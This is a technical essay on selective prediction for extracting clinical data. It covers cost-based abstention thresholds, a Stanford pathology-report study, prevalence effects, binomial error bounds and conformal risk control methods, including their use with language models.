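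$$\text{yes: } (1-p)\,c_{\text{FP}}, \qquad \text{no: } p\,c_{\text{FN}}, \qquad \text{abstain: } c_{\text{abstain}}.$$

Answering no is cheaper than abstaining when $p\,c_{\text{FN}} < c_{\text{abstain}}$. Answering yes is cheaper than abstaining when $(1-p)\,c_{\text{FP}} < c_{\text{abstain}}$. Solving each for $p$ gives the rule:

$$\text{answer} = \begin{cases} \text{no} & \text{if } p < \dfrac{c_{\text{abstain}}}{c_{\text{FN}}} \\[2ex] \text{yes} & \text{if } p > 1 - \dfrac{c_{\text{abstain}}}{c_{\text{FP}}} \\[2ex] \text{abstain} & \text{in between.} \end{cases}$$

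The natural unit of cost is one manual review, so $c_{\text{abstain}} = 1$. Suppose a false positive is as bad as 13.5 reviews and a false negative as bad as 8. The system should then answer no when $p$ is below $1/8 = 0.125$ and yes when $p$ is above $1 - 1/13.5 = 0.926$. At $p = 0.05$ it answers no, at an expected cost of 0.4 reviews. At $p = 0.5$ a person should read the chart, because answering no has an expected cost of 4 reviews and answering yes has a higher one. The system must be at least 92.6% confident to answer yes but only 87.5% confident to answer no, because wrongly including a patient is the worse mistake.

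The middle zone vanishes when the lower threshold reaches the upper one, which happens when

$$\frac{1}{c_{\text{FP}}} + \frac{1}{c_{\text{FN}}} \ge \frac{1}{c_{\text{abstain}}}.$$

With the costs above, abstaining would stay worthwhile until a review became about five times as expensive. If both kinds of error cost the same, the abstention zone vanishes once a review costs half as much as an error, because guessing at random has an expected cost of half an error. Without an abstention zone, the system answers every time, using a single threshold at $c_{\text{FP}}/(c_{\text{FP}} + c_{\text{FN}})$.

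Chow's 1970 rule is the special case in which both errors cost 1 and an abstention costs $c$. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes it as two thresholds, $c$ and $1-c$, and points out that the exact probability matters only near them. With $c = 0.2$, a chart with a probability of 0.88 gets the same "yes" as one with 0.96. Calibration therefore only has to be good near the thresholds. Tortorella later allowed the cost of a rejection to differ between positive and negative cases, as *MOBA* (2019) describes. That would suit a registry where a chart with cancer takes much longer to read than one without.

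*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which they never are in practice. Instead of using error costs, it proposes setting separate limits on the share of positives and the share of negatives that the system may reject.

The thresholds in the example, 0.125 and 0.926, are also correct only if the reviewer makes no mistakes. If reviewers get 5% of charts wrong in either direction, an abstention costs one review plus the expected cost of the reviewer's error, and the thresholds move to about 0.20 and 0.89. The system should then answer more often, because a less reliable review is worth less.

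### A survey of six people

The costs of 13.5 and 8 come from Swaminathan, Lopez and colleagues (2022), whose preprint *Selective prediction for extracting unstructured clinical data* applied this method to pathology reports from Stanford Hospital. They extracted four yes/no variables. One was a confirmed diagnosis of primary glioblastoma, in 659 charts from 629 patients. The other three came from 601 charts of 298 patients with rectal cancer: whether surgeons had removed a rectal tumour, whether they had performed a low anterior resection, which removes part of the rectum, and whether they had performed an abdominoperineal resection, which also removes the anus.

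Each model was a logistic regression on the words and short phrases in a report, weighted by how distinctive they were, with a penalty that discarded most of them. The team trained the models on 60% of the charts and tested them on the rest. Because the team split the data by chart, reports on the same patient could appear in both the training and test sets, which tends to make results look better than they should.

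To set the costs, the team asked clinicians and abstractors to imagine building a glioblastoma dataset for outcomes research and quality improvement. The team asked how many charts they would read by hand to avoid wrongly including one healthy patient, and how many to avoid leaving out one patient with glioblastoma. Seven people replied, and the team dropped one outlier. The other six averaged 13.5 charts for a false positive (range 10 to 20) and 8 for a false negative (range 3 to 15).

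Those ranges affect the lower threshold more than the upper one. The upper threshold would be 0.90 for the respondent who valued a false positive least and 0.95 for the one who valued it most. The lower threshold would range from 0.07 to 0.33. Some respondents would have let the software discard a chart with a one-in-four chance of glioblastoma, while others would have wanted a person to read it.

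Swaminathan and colleagues didn't calculate the thresholds from the formula. They used a grid search, which tries many pairs of thresholds and keeps the pair with the lowest total cost. For glioblastoma it chose 0.27 and 0.90, where the formula gives 0.125 and 0.926. Calibration explains part of the difference. The preprint reports a calibration slope of 1.22 and an intercept of −0.38 for this model, which, if both come from the same regression, means

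$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -0.38 + 1.22\,\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p},$$

where $\hat p$ is the model's probability and $p$ the actual one. On the model's own scale, the formula's thresholds become 0.22 and 0.92, close to what the search found.

| Variable | Charts tested | Coverage | Errors when always answering | Errors among accepted | Change in total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Glioblastoma | 264 | 57% | 30 | 6 | −51% |
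| Rectal tumour removed | 240 | 91% | 24 | 15 | −16% |
| Abdominoperineal resection | 394 | 95% | 13 | 5 | −35% |
| Low anterior resection | 353 | 90% | 22 | 5 | −41% |

For glioblastoma, abstaining cut the error rate from 11.4% of all charts to 4.0% of the accepted ones, but reviewers had to read 114 of the 264 charts. Most of the errors removed were false positives, which fell from 20 to 2, while false negatives fell from 10 to 4.

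Abstention cut the cost by 51% compared with always answering, but only by about a third compared with reading every chart by hand. Reading all 264 charts would cost 264 by the survey's measure, which assumes that human review is always right. The classifier cost 350 when it always answered, which was worse than using no classifier, and 173 when it could abstain. The team also tried to identify glioblastoma from data already in coded form, which cost 1,141 with diagnosis codes, 1,337 with procedure codes and 1,269 with drug records. Selective prediction therefore helps a research group far more if it would otherwise have relied on diagnosis codes, which missed 38% of the cases, than if it would have read the charts.

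The reported totals for the three rectal cancer variables don't fit costs of 13.5, 8 and 1, but they fit 8, 4 and 1 exactly. For abdominoperineal resection, 2 false positives, 3 false negatives and 19 abstentions come to $16 + 12 + 19 = 47$, the published figure. Swaminathan and colleagues don't mention a second set of costs or explain why the two operations have 394 and 353 test charts, when 40% of 601 is 240.

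The variable with the smallest saving, removal of a rectal tumour, also had the worst calibration. Its model had a calibration slope of 0.52, which usually means that a model has overfitted its training data and gives probabilities that are too extreme. The search set the threshold for accepting a "yes" at 0.70, where the actual probability was near 0.53 according to the calibration figures. Eight of the ten false positives were accepted. A threshold calculated from costs of 8, 4 and 1 and corrected for calibration would have been 0.99.

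A low overall rejection rate can also hide a much higher rate among positive charts. The model for low anterior resection abstained on 10% of all charts, but on 32% of those where the patient had had the operation. The published rates imply 66 such charts, of which the software found 41, missed 4 and passed 21 to a reviewer. For abdominoperineal resection, the system rejected 25% of the positive charts and 2% of the negative ones. This does no harm if reviewers read every rejected chart, but a team short of time that dropped those charts would lose a quarter to a third of the patients it was looking for, while reporting that it had automated 90% or 95% of the work. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* proposes a separate cap on rejected positives, which would at least expose the problem.

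The figures above come from the preprint. The 2023 journal version added a fifth variable, depression, in 1,563 clinical notes, tested two more kinds of classifier (random forests and support vector machines), and varied the three costs. The depression classifiers abstained on 0% to 97% of notes, and the change in total cost ranged from −58% to +9%. The formula predicts this wide range of abstention, because the middle zone disappears when the cost of review is high and covers nearly everything when it is low.

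The 9% increase is more surprising, because a system with two thresholds is equivalent to one that never abstains when the thresholds are equal. It should therefore never do worse on the notes used to choose the thresholds. An increase can occur only when thresholds that worked well on those notes work less well on the test notes. Any threshold chosen by search carries this risk, and choosing two increases it somewhat.

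### Aiming for an accuracy instead

Many teams never decide how many reviews it is worth doing to avoid one error. They fix an error tolerance $\alpha$ and automate as much as they can within it, as US cancer registries do with their 97% target for accuracy. According to *Second opinion needed*, an article on uncertainty in medical machine learning, a rule based on an error tolerance can be converted into one based on the tradeoff between errors and reviews, and vice versa. The conversion is easy if confidence is calibrated. An extraction exactly at the confidence threshold $\tau$ has a $1-\tau$ chance of being wrong, so the team reviews $1/(1-\tau)$ such extractions, on average, to catch one error. A team with a threshold of 0.99 is therefore treating an avoided error as worth 100 reviews, even if nobody chose that number.

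A system can meet a target for its average error rate even when some of its extractions are unreliable. Suppose it makes 1,000 extractions, of which 900 have a 99% chance of being right and 100 have a 60% chance. It will make about 49 errors, so a team with a 5% tolerance can accept everything and report that it met its target. Yet about 40 of those errors will be in the 100 doubtful extractions. A reviewer who checked only those 100 could remove most of the errors, at a rate of two and a half reviews per error.

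Setting the threshold from costs alone does not limit the overall error rate. If each of 1,000 extractions has a 91% chance of being right and an error costs as much as 10 reviews, accepting an extraction has an expected cost of 0.9 reviews. That is slightly less than the cost of reviewing it, so the system should accept them all, and about 9% of the entries in the database will be wrong. Nobody chose that error rate, and a regulator or journal might well reject it. Among the glioblastoma charts that the Stanford model accepted as negative, 9% were actually positive.

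An overall target also counts false positives and false negatives equally. A team that prefers a target can avoid this by setting separate targets for "yes" and "no" answers. A team that prefers to assign costs to errors can compute the error rates those costs produce before adopting them. Using both methods takes little extra work, since both calculations use the same labelled charts.

### Human-level accuracy

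The target error rate usually comes from the people who do the work now. If trained abstractors get 5% of entries wrong, it seems unreasonable to demand a lower error rate from software. In *Approach to machine learning for extraction of real-world data variables*, Flatiron Health, a company that supplies cancer data to researchers, reports that its models match or outperform human abstractors on certain tasks.

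A human benchmark depends on which human is chosen. In *Fully Automated Abstraction of Longitudinal Breast Oncology Records*, Dickerson, McClure and colleagues (2026) had language models reconstruct the treatment of 100 patients whose charts had a median length of 3,100 pages. They used one breast cancer specialist's reading as the reference and compared it with those of a second specialist, research coordinators and four language models. They measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of items on both by the number on at least one.

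| | Overlap on cancer drugs | Overlap on exact lines of therapy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second specialist | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Best language model | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Second-best language model | 0.90 | 0.73 |

A line of therapy is a drug or combination that a patient takes until the doctor changes the plan. All four models did better than the research coordinators on drug treatment, but even the best models did worse than the specialists. The realistic comparison is with whoever would otherwise do the work, which is often the coordinators because research groups rarely have specialists to spare for reading charts.

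The second specialist's results also limit how high a target can sensibly be set. Two experts overlapped by only 0.86 on lines of therapy, so the second expert would also fail a required overlap of 0.95. For the other variables, such as tumour stage and dates of recurrence, Dickerson and colleagues looked for more than 90% agreement in at least two models, and they call that figure arbitrary.

Any score measured against human abstraction includes the abstractors' mistakes. Swaminathan and colleagues reviewed the 25 errors attributed to their three rectal cancer models and found that 7 were the abstractors' errors. For removal of a rectal tumour, the software had correctly classified four of the eight charts counted as false positives. A team that tightened its threshold to eliminate those four would have sent more charts to the abstractors, who had made the original mistakes.

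Even a fair comparison with abstractors doesn't settle whether the data are good enough. In *Can You Trust Real-World Data Extracted by a Large Language Model (LLM)?*, Estevez (2025) describes Flatiron's finding that variables with high individual accuracy could still make a poor dataset. A date that is wrong by a few days can put a treatment before the diagnosis. Overall accuracy may also hide weaker results for one drug or subgroup, and errors accumulate when a study combines variables. If a study needs five variables for each patient and each is right 97% of the time, only about 86% of patients will have all five right, assuming independent errors.

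Flatiron therefore adds a test that reruns known analyses on the extracted data. *Replication of Real-World Evidence in Oncology Using Electronic Health Record Data* did this for lung cancer, selecting and analysing patients once with expert-abstracted data and once with machine-extracted data, and the conclusions were similar. Dickerson and colleagues also found similar survival curves and hazard ratios with both kinds of data, though with 100 patients they could have detected only a large difference. Such a test measures the error that matters to the study, but it works only for questions that have already been answered.

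### What the data are for

The Stanford survey concerned a research dataset, and its costs apply only to that dataset. In *Data Curation Best Practices and Innovations for Real-World Evidence*, D’Ambrosio, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) distinguish data that are fit for use, because they meet basic technical standards, from data that are fit for purpose, because they suit a particular research question. They note that existing frameworks have no common threshold for how much missing data is acceptable, and they want guidance that lets the threshold depend on the research question. For AI, they recommend weighing risk against benefit in each context, with human abstractors as the benchmark where the value is high and the risk is low.

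Suppose a hospital wants to find every patient who might qualify for a trial, and a nurse will check each name before anyone contacts the patient. A false positive then requires one check, the same as an abstention, so the system needs only one threshold. It discards a record if $p$ is below $c_{\text{abstain}}/c_{\text{FN}}$ and passes everything else to the nurse. If missing a patient is as bad as 50 checks, that threshold is 0.02. Chubak, Pocobelli and Weiss (2012) likewise prioritize high sensitivity (recall) when a more accurate measurement will follow.

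*Improving sensitivity of machine learning methods for automated case identification* shows that raising sensitivity can lower specificity, the share of non-cases correctly left out. The study trained four algorithms on patient records concerning liver and bile-duct disease, using increasing costs for misclassification. For one of them, MyC, raising the cost from 1 to 25 increased sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.96 but reduced specificity from 0.68 to 0.47. At a cost of 800, MyC flagged every record. The support vector machine's sensitivity stayed between 0.86 and 0.87 at every cost. Because a higher cost in training may not change a classifier's behavior as intended, a team has to check the resulting error rates.

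A research cohort has no nurse at the end, and false positives go straight into the analysis. How many there are depends heavily on how common the condition is. Take 10,000 patients, of whom 2% have the disease, and software with 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity:

| | Has the disease | Does not | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software answers yes | 190 | 196 | 386 |
| Software answers no | 10 | 9,604 | 9,614 |
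| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Just over half of the 386 people for whom the software answers "yes" don't have the disease. The software is wrong about only 2% of healthy patients, but there are 49 times as many of them as sick ones. Overall accuracy is still 97.9%, which would satisfy a 97% target, and software that answered "no" for everybody would do slightly better, at 98%. For a rare condition, the error tolerance has to apply to the "yes" answers alone.

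The same sensitivity and specificity give a very different cohort when prevalence is higher. About 64% of the glioblastoma test charts at Stanford were positive, because the team had first selected reports that contained the word "glioblastoma". At that prevalence, nearly 99% of the "yes" answers would be right. *PheValuator Development and Evaluation of a Phenotype Algorithm Evaluator* (2019) warns that precision from a validation study may not apply to a population with a different prevalence. It cites a review of 33 validation studies, all of which reported precision, but only 11 of them reported sensitivity and only 5 reported specificity. Without sensitivity and specificity, a reader can't work out what the precision would be in another population.

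For 95% of the cohort to be genuine cases without human review, the software would need a specificity of about 99.9%. Alternatively, someone could read the 386 charts marked "yes", under 4% of the total, and remove all 196 false positives, though this would not recover the 10 missed patients. When the condition is rare, checking the positives takes little work, so a team should set the upper threshold very high or not use automatic "yes" answers at all.

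Estimating a rate is a more forgiving use, because errors in opposite directions cancel. In the example they don't cancel by themselves: the software reports a prevalence of 3.86%, nearly twice the true figure. But if the team knows the sensitivity and specificity, it can correct the estimate:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{reported rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.0386 - 0.02}{0.93} = 0.02.$$

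A dataset can therefore give the right count even if it is useless as a list of patients. *A primer on quantitative bias analysis with positive predictive values* covers a related method, which uses precision to calculate how much bias the wrong outcomes cause. A team with well-calibrated probabilities could skip thresholds and add up the values of $p$, since their sum is the expected number of cases.

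When the condition is rare, a small error in the assumed specificity can substantially change the corrected rate. If the software's actual specificity were 98.5% and the team corrected for 98%, the team would report a rate of 1.5% instead of 2%. The cost formula also doesn't suit counting cases, because it adds false positives and false negatives together, while the error in a count depends on the difference between them.

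Comparing two rates is even harder. Suppose a treatment halves the risk of an event from 2% to 1%, and software with the same sensitivity and specificity reads the trial's outcomes from the notes. It would report rates of 3.86% and 2.93%, so the treatment would seem to cut the risk by only about a quarter. *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records*, a paper on measuring trial outcomes from notes, warns that ignoring such errors can leave a study with too little statistical power and improper estimates. If the software reads one group's notes less accurately than the other's, the comparison can be wrong in either direction.

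A doctor treating one patient can't use any of these repairs, because an error in that patient's record doesn't cancel against an error in someone else's. If the software is deciding whether a patient has a penicillin allergy, one missed allergy might reasonably count as much as 1,000 reviews. The rule would then allow an automatic "no" only when $p$ is below 0.001. A calibration set of a few hundred notes is too small to verify such a low probability, so in practice a person would have to check every "no".

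## How much labelled data a promised error rate requires

A threshold that gives a 5% error rate on the calibration set will often give a higher one on new records, partly because of chance. Suppose the system accepts 200 calibration items and 10 of them are wrong. The long-run error rate at that threshold could still be 7%, because at that rate a sample of 200 would contain 10 or fewer errors about one time in six.

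Choosing the threshold on the same data makes this worse, because a team that tries many thresholds and keeps one that meets its target tends to keep one whose measured error rate is low by chance. If a team tested ten thresholds, each with a true error rate of 7% and each on its own 200 accepted items, the chance that at least one would show an error rate of 5% or less is 84%. The effect is weaker when the thresholds are tried on a single calibration set, because they accept many of the same items.

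Geifman and El-Yaniv chose thresholds for their CIFAR-10 image classifier on about 5,000 images and tested them on another 5,000. At five of their six error targets, the error rate was higher on the second set. At the 1% target, it rose from 0.79% to 0.92%.

### An upper bound on the error rate

The remedy is to compare the tolerance with an upper bound on the error rate instead of the observed rate. If $n$ accepted calibration items contain $k$ errors, the bound $b$ is the solution of

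$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta.$$

The left side is the chance of seeing $k$ errors or fewer in $n$ items when the true error rate is $b$. The team chooses $\delta$, the risk it will accept of the bound being too low. With $\delta = 5\%$, at least 95% of calibration sets would give a bound at or above the true error rate. This is called the exact binomial or Clopper–Pearson bound.

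With no errors, the equation reduces to $(1-b)^n = \delta$, so

$$n = \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-b)}.$$

For 95% confidence, the number of accepted, labelled items required is:

| Errors seen | Error rate below 5% | Below 1% | Below 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 | 7,752 |

Only accepted items count towards the required sample, so if a team labels items at random and the system accepts 70% of them, the team must label about 430 to have 299 that count. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) notes a related problem with scientific questions, where estimates of selective risk become unstable when the system accepts very few items.

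The 700 accepted drug doses in the earlier example contained 7 errors, a rate of 1%, but the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 1.9%. The team would need 1,312 accepted doses with only 7 errors to show, at the same confidence level, that the rate is below 1%. The heart MRI system had one error in 100 checked values above its threshold, which gives an upper bound of 4.7%.

The numbers in the table are also optimistic for planning, because the team doesn't know in advance how many errors it will see. If the true error rate is 0.5%, the chance of finding no errors in 299 items is only 22%. With 1,312 items and up to 7 errors allowed, the chance of passing the 1% test rises to about two in three. The test is designed so that a system whose true error rate is exactly 1% will almost always fail, however many labels the team collects.

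The choice of bound matters too. Many papers use Hoeffding's inequality, which is simpler to calculate:

$$b = \frac{k}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

If the labelled sample contains no errors, Hoeffding's bound requires 600 items to support a 5% error limit with 95% confidence and 14,979 to support a 1% limit, while the exact binomial bound requires 59 and 299. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) recommends always using the exact binomial bound when each output is simply right or wrong.

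### Correcting for the number of thresholds

The table assumes that the team fixed its threshold before looking at the labels. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method searches for a threshold and corrects for the search:

1. Sort the $m$ calibration items by confidence score.
2. Set the threshold at the middle item, and count the accepted items and their errors.
3. Calculate the exact binomial bound, but with $\delta/K$ in place of $\delta$, where $K = \lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ is the number of thresholds the search will try.
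4. If the bound is below $\alpha$, try a lower threshold, halfway through the remaining range. Otherwise try a higher one.
5. After $K$ steps, return the last threshold and its bound.

Dividing $\delta$ by $K$ keeps the chance that any of the $K$ bounds fails to at most $\delta$, because that chance is no more than the sum of their separate chances. The last threshold may not have passed, so the team has to check its bound before using that threshold and, if it didn't pass, go back to one that did.

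With this correction, the number of labelled items required grows only logarithmically with $K$. For a 1% limit with no errors, it rises from 299 for one threshold to 528 for ten and 757 for a hundred. For the 700 doses, the bound rises from 1.9% to 2.4% if the team tried ten thresholds.

The argument has a gap, however, because the exact bound applies to a threshold fixed beforehand, while each new threshold in the search depends on the errors already observed. A safer version fixes a list of candidate thresholds in advance and divides $\delta$ by the length of the list.

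The published bounds are also lower than those the formula gives. At the 1% target for CIFAR-10, about 31 of some 3,900 accepted calibration images were wrong. With $\delta = 0.1\%$ divided among 13 thresholds, the bound should be about 1.5%, but the paper reports 0.99%. For ImageNet, the paper guarantees 2% error at almost 60% coverage, but the same calculation gives about 2.3%. None of the test error rates exceeded its published bound, but the experiments don't support 99.9% confidence in bounds that low.

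A team can avoid the correction by splitting its labelled data, choosing a threshold on one part and calculating a single bound on the other. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which is about checking mathematical answers, proves guarantees for both approaches. When there are no errors and $\delta = 5\%$, an even split doubles the number of labels required. The correction for 20 thresholds also doubles it, because $\ln(0.05/20)$ is twice $\ln 0.05$. With more than 20 thresholds, the split therefore needs fewer labels than the correction.

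### Testing thresholds in order

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) tests, for each threshold, the hypothesis that the selective risk exceeds $\alpha$. The p-value is the chance of seeing no more errors than the calibration set contained if the risk were exactly $\alpha$. With 7 errors in 700 doses and $\alpha = 2\%$, it is about 3%. The threshold therefore passes at $\delta = 5\%$ if it is the only one tested. If ten thresholds share the 5% equally, each needs a p-value of 0.5% or less, and this one fails.

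Testing the thresholds in a fixed order avoids that division. The team starts with a strict threshold and moves to looser ones, using the full 5% each time, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can approve a threshold that is too loose only if it passes the first such threshold in the order, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The team must choose the order before it sees which calibration answers are right.

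A very strict starting threshold accepts too few items to pass. In an experiment with $\alpha = 15\%$ and $\delta = 10\%$, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 images. For a 1% tolerance at 95% confidence, the first threshold must accept at least 299 items to pass. If it accepts exactly 299 and one is wrong, the procedure stops and approves nothing, so it is better to start with a threshold that accepts more. The procedure can also start from several thresholds, but they must then split $\delta$ between them.

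### Why selective risk needs care

The method of Bates and colleagues needs no correction for multiple thresholds, but like conformal prediction, it produces sets of answers. Adding an answer to a set can't make it miss the truth, so the risk of a miss never rises as the sets grow. The method calculates an upper bound on this risk for every set size, then chooses the smallest size for which the bounds at that size and all larger sizes are below $\alpha$. The true risk at the chosen size can exceed $\alpha$ only if the bound fails at the point where the true risk crosses $\alpha$, which has probability at most $\delta$.

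Selective risk, however, can rise or fall as the threshold gets stricter. If a system accepts 100 items and 5 are wrong, its selective risk is 5%. If a stricter threshold then rejects 20 correct items, the risk rises to 5 in 80, or 6.25%. More data will not necessarily remove this pattern, because a system that assigns high confidence to numbers misread from poor scans may have its highest error rate among its most confident extractions.

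*COIN* (2025), a method for language models that answer questions, assumes that the error rate among accepted answers typically rises as the threshold loosens. This is reasonable for a score that ranks answers well, but it may not hold for a new model or field. Testing a fixed list of thresholds, either with a correction for multiple tests or in a fixed order, remains valid even if the error rate sometimes falls as the threshold loosens.

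### Guarantees that hold on average

All the guarantees so far concern the threshold that a team actually gets: with probability at least $1-\delta$, its true error rate is no higher than $\alpha$. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a weaker guarantee that the average error, over all the calibration sets a team might have drawn, is at most $\alpha$. For a loss that is 0 or 1 and never rises as the setting becomes more cautious, the rule is to choose the least cautious setting with

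$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $k$ is the number of errors among $n$ calibration items. With no errors, limits of 5%, 1% and 0.1% require only 19, 99 and 999 items, about a third of the numbers in the table.

Suppose 100 hospitals each set their own threshold with a 5% limit on the error rate. A guarantee on average would allow half of them to have a true error rate of 3% and the other half 7%. With a 95% probability guarantee, at most about five hospitals should exceed 5%, though they could exceed it by any amount. A company that runs the same extraction at many sites might accept the average guarantee. A single registry should prefer the 95% guarantee because it has only one calibration set.

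*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) attributes a high-probability guarantee to conformal risk control, although the paper that introduced the method proves only a guarantee that holds on average.

Conformal risk control also can't be applied directly to selective risk. Its authors prove that when the loss can rise as well as fall, the expected loss may come arbitrarily close to the worst possible value. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, show where the problem arises. They give each item a loss of

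$$L = \begin{cases} 1-\alpha & \text{if accepted and wrong} \\ -\alpha & \text{if accepted and right} \\ 0 & \text{if rejected.} \end{cases}$$

If the system accepts at least one answer, the average loss is at most zero exactly when selective risk is at most $\alpha$. Raising the threshold can raise or lower the total loss, because each wrong answer newly rejected subtracts $1-\alpha$ and each right answer newly rejected adds $\alpha$.

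Lin and Dong require the calibration data to meet the target error rate at the chosen threshold and at every stricter one, with a small safety margin. Their guarantee holds only in the limit as the calibration set grows, not for a set of any given size. On MedMCQA, a collection of medical multiple-choice questions, they aimed for an error rate of at most 15%. Two small open models averaged 13.8% while answering 58.7% of the questions. Coverage was about 7 percentage points higher than with a Hoeffding bound, but some of that gain may come from the looseness of Hoeffding's bound. The exact binomial bound would have been a fairer comparison.

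Two other papers from 2026 do cover calibration sets of limited size. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves that the average risk can exceed the target by an amount that grows with the logarithm of the number of thresholds and shrinks as the calibration set grows. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) bases its correction on stability, which is how much the error changes when the team adds or removes one calibration item. If one item can move the threshold far, the team has to aim for a lower error rate.

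Angelopoulos tested this on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90%. The estimated correction was only 0.6 percentage points, and it raised accuracy from slightly below 90% to slightly above. The paper estimates the correction by resampling the calibration data and doesn't prove that the estimate is always large enough. *Learn then Test* accepted fewer images, as expected from its stronger guarantee.

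### Guarantees for language models

None of these methods needs access to the inside of a model, so they work with any of the confidence scores described earlier. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, apply the exact binomial bound to language models. They fix a list of $K$ thresholds in advance, calculate each bound with $\delta/K$, and choose the loosest threshold whose bound is at most $\alpha$. If none passes, the method reports that the target is unattainable, and the team then knows to collect more labels, improve the confidence score or relax the tolerance.

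Anyone who uses the method should follow the theorem, not the printed algorithm. The algorithm tries every score in the calibration set as a threshold without dividing $\delta$ among them. With 1,000 different scores, it makes 1,000 attempts at a 5% risk each, and the proof doesn't cover that.

A better confidence score can reduce the number of labels needed, because fewer errors among the accepted items lower the bound on the error rate. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) train models to rank their right answers above their wrong ones. A team using such a model still has to calibrate the threshold, and even with a perfect ranking it would need at least 299 labelled accepted items for a 1% limit.

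### A rare field

Suppose a registry wants a field that appears in one pathology report in 200, and the system accepts 70% of the values it extracts. The system would have to process about 85,000 reports to get 299 accepted values, though the team could check only those values. A hospital that writes 20,000 pathology reports a year would take more than four years to produce that many, and its forms and wording may change in that time. A 5% limit on the error rate would require about 17,000 reports. If the team has only 20 accepted values and all are correct, the upper bound on the error rate is 13.9%.

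Pooling a rare field with common ones makes the sample larger, but the guarantee covers only the average error rate across the pooled fields. For example, if the rare field supplied 1% of the accepted values and was wrong half the time, the pool would still meet a 1% tolerance if the other fields had an error rate of 0.5%.

Salem and colleagues instead set a separate threshold for each group of questions and divide $\delta$ among the groups. They leave out any group with fewer than 30 labelled examples, since small groups can't pass even without errors. Thirty may still be too few, because if five groups share a $\delta$ of 5%, each needs 44 accepted items without an error to show an error rate below 10%. With 50 fields and a 1% tolerance, each field needs 688 such items, or 34,400 in total. If $\delta$ were not divided, each field would need only 299, but two or three of the 50 could be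 expected to exceed the tolerance.

Separate limits on wrong "yes" and wrong "no" answers also require separate counts. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) addresses how to control both error rates at once. For a rare condition, accepted "yes" answers will usually be harder to collect.

The same arithmetic applies to experiments that test these methods. Salem and colleagues saw no violations of the error limit in 500 trials for two of their models, and they note that this is consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 0.6%.

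### Several items from one report

The binomial formula treats every item as an independent draw, but extractions from the same report tend to succeed or fail together. A bad scan can spoil every dose on a page. If each report supplies $r$ items and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, a common approximation for the number of independent items they are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(r-1)\rho}.$$

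With 10 doses per note and a correlation of 0.2, the 700 doses are worth about 250 independent ones. The upper bound on their error rate rises from 1.9% to nearly 3%, and a team that saw no errors would need about 840 doses instead of 299. If all the doses in a note were always right or wrong together, the effective sample size would be the number of notes.

One solution is to pick one accepted item at random from each report. The items are then independent if the reports are, but a short report counts as much as a long one. Another is to treat the whole report as the unit, as Angelopoulos and colleagues do in *Learn then Test* with images that contain several objects. The loss is then a fraction, such as 2 wrong doses out of 10, so the team needs a bound for averages instead of the exact binomial bound. If a patient has several reports, it is safer to treat the patient as the unit.

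For the same reason, all of a patient's reports should go into only one of the training, calibration and test sets. Doctors often copy text from one note to the next, so a model trained on Monday's note may do unusually well on Tuesday's. If Tuesday's note is in the calibration set, the error rate will look too low, and a binomial bound does not correct for that.

The guarantee covers one fixed system, including the model, the prompt and any rules that clean up its answers. If a supplier updates the model, the team needs new calibration data. The calibration records must also come from the same distribution as the new records, although Bates and colleagues point out that the training data need not. A random sample of recent reports is therefore better than an old set that is already labelled. When the mix of questions changed in Salem and colleagues' study, the error rate under a single threshold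 exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. In Shrestha and Kim's study of medical text, some accepted extractions also missed their target.

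## Which kinds of medical content can be automated

Whether a team can automate a kind of content, such as drug interactions or dates of diagnosis, depends on its error tolerance $\alpha$, the base error $e$ and the ranking quality of the confidence score. Suppose the system accepts only the share $c$ of items with the highest scores, and write $r(c)$ for the error rate among them, so that $r(1) = e$. The decision is then

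$$\begin{cases} \text{accept everything} & \text{if } e \le \alpha \\ \text{accept part} & \text{if } e > \alpha \text{ but } r(c) \le \alpha \text{ at some useful coverage } c \\ \text{leave it to people} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The 1,000 drug doses in the earlier example had a base error of 6%. A team that tolerates 10% error would accept them all, and one that tolerates 1% would accept the top 700. A team that tolerates only 0.1% would have to leave them all to people, because 1,000 labelled doses are too few to show that the error rate is that low, even if the accepted ones contain no errors. How much coverage is useful depends on the cost of running the system, and few teams would maintain a threshold to automate 3% of a field.

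The right fix for content that is sent to human review depends on why it was sent there. If the model is usually wrong, the team needs a better extractor, because even a perfect confidence ranking could accept only a small share of answers. That share is at most $(1-e)/(1-\alpha)$, where $e$ is the model's overall error rate and $\alpha$ is the error rate allowed among accepted answers. If the model is usually right but its most confident answers include too many errors, a better confidence score might be enough. Published studies often attribute both problems to the model's overall error rate.

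### Drug labels, section by section

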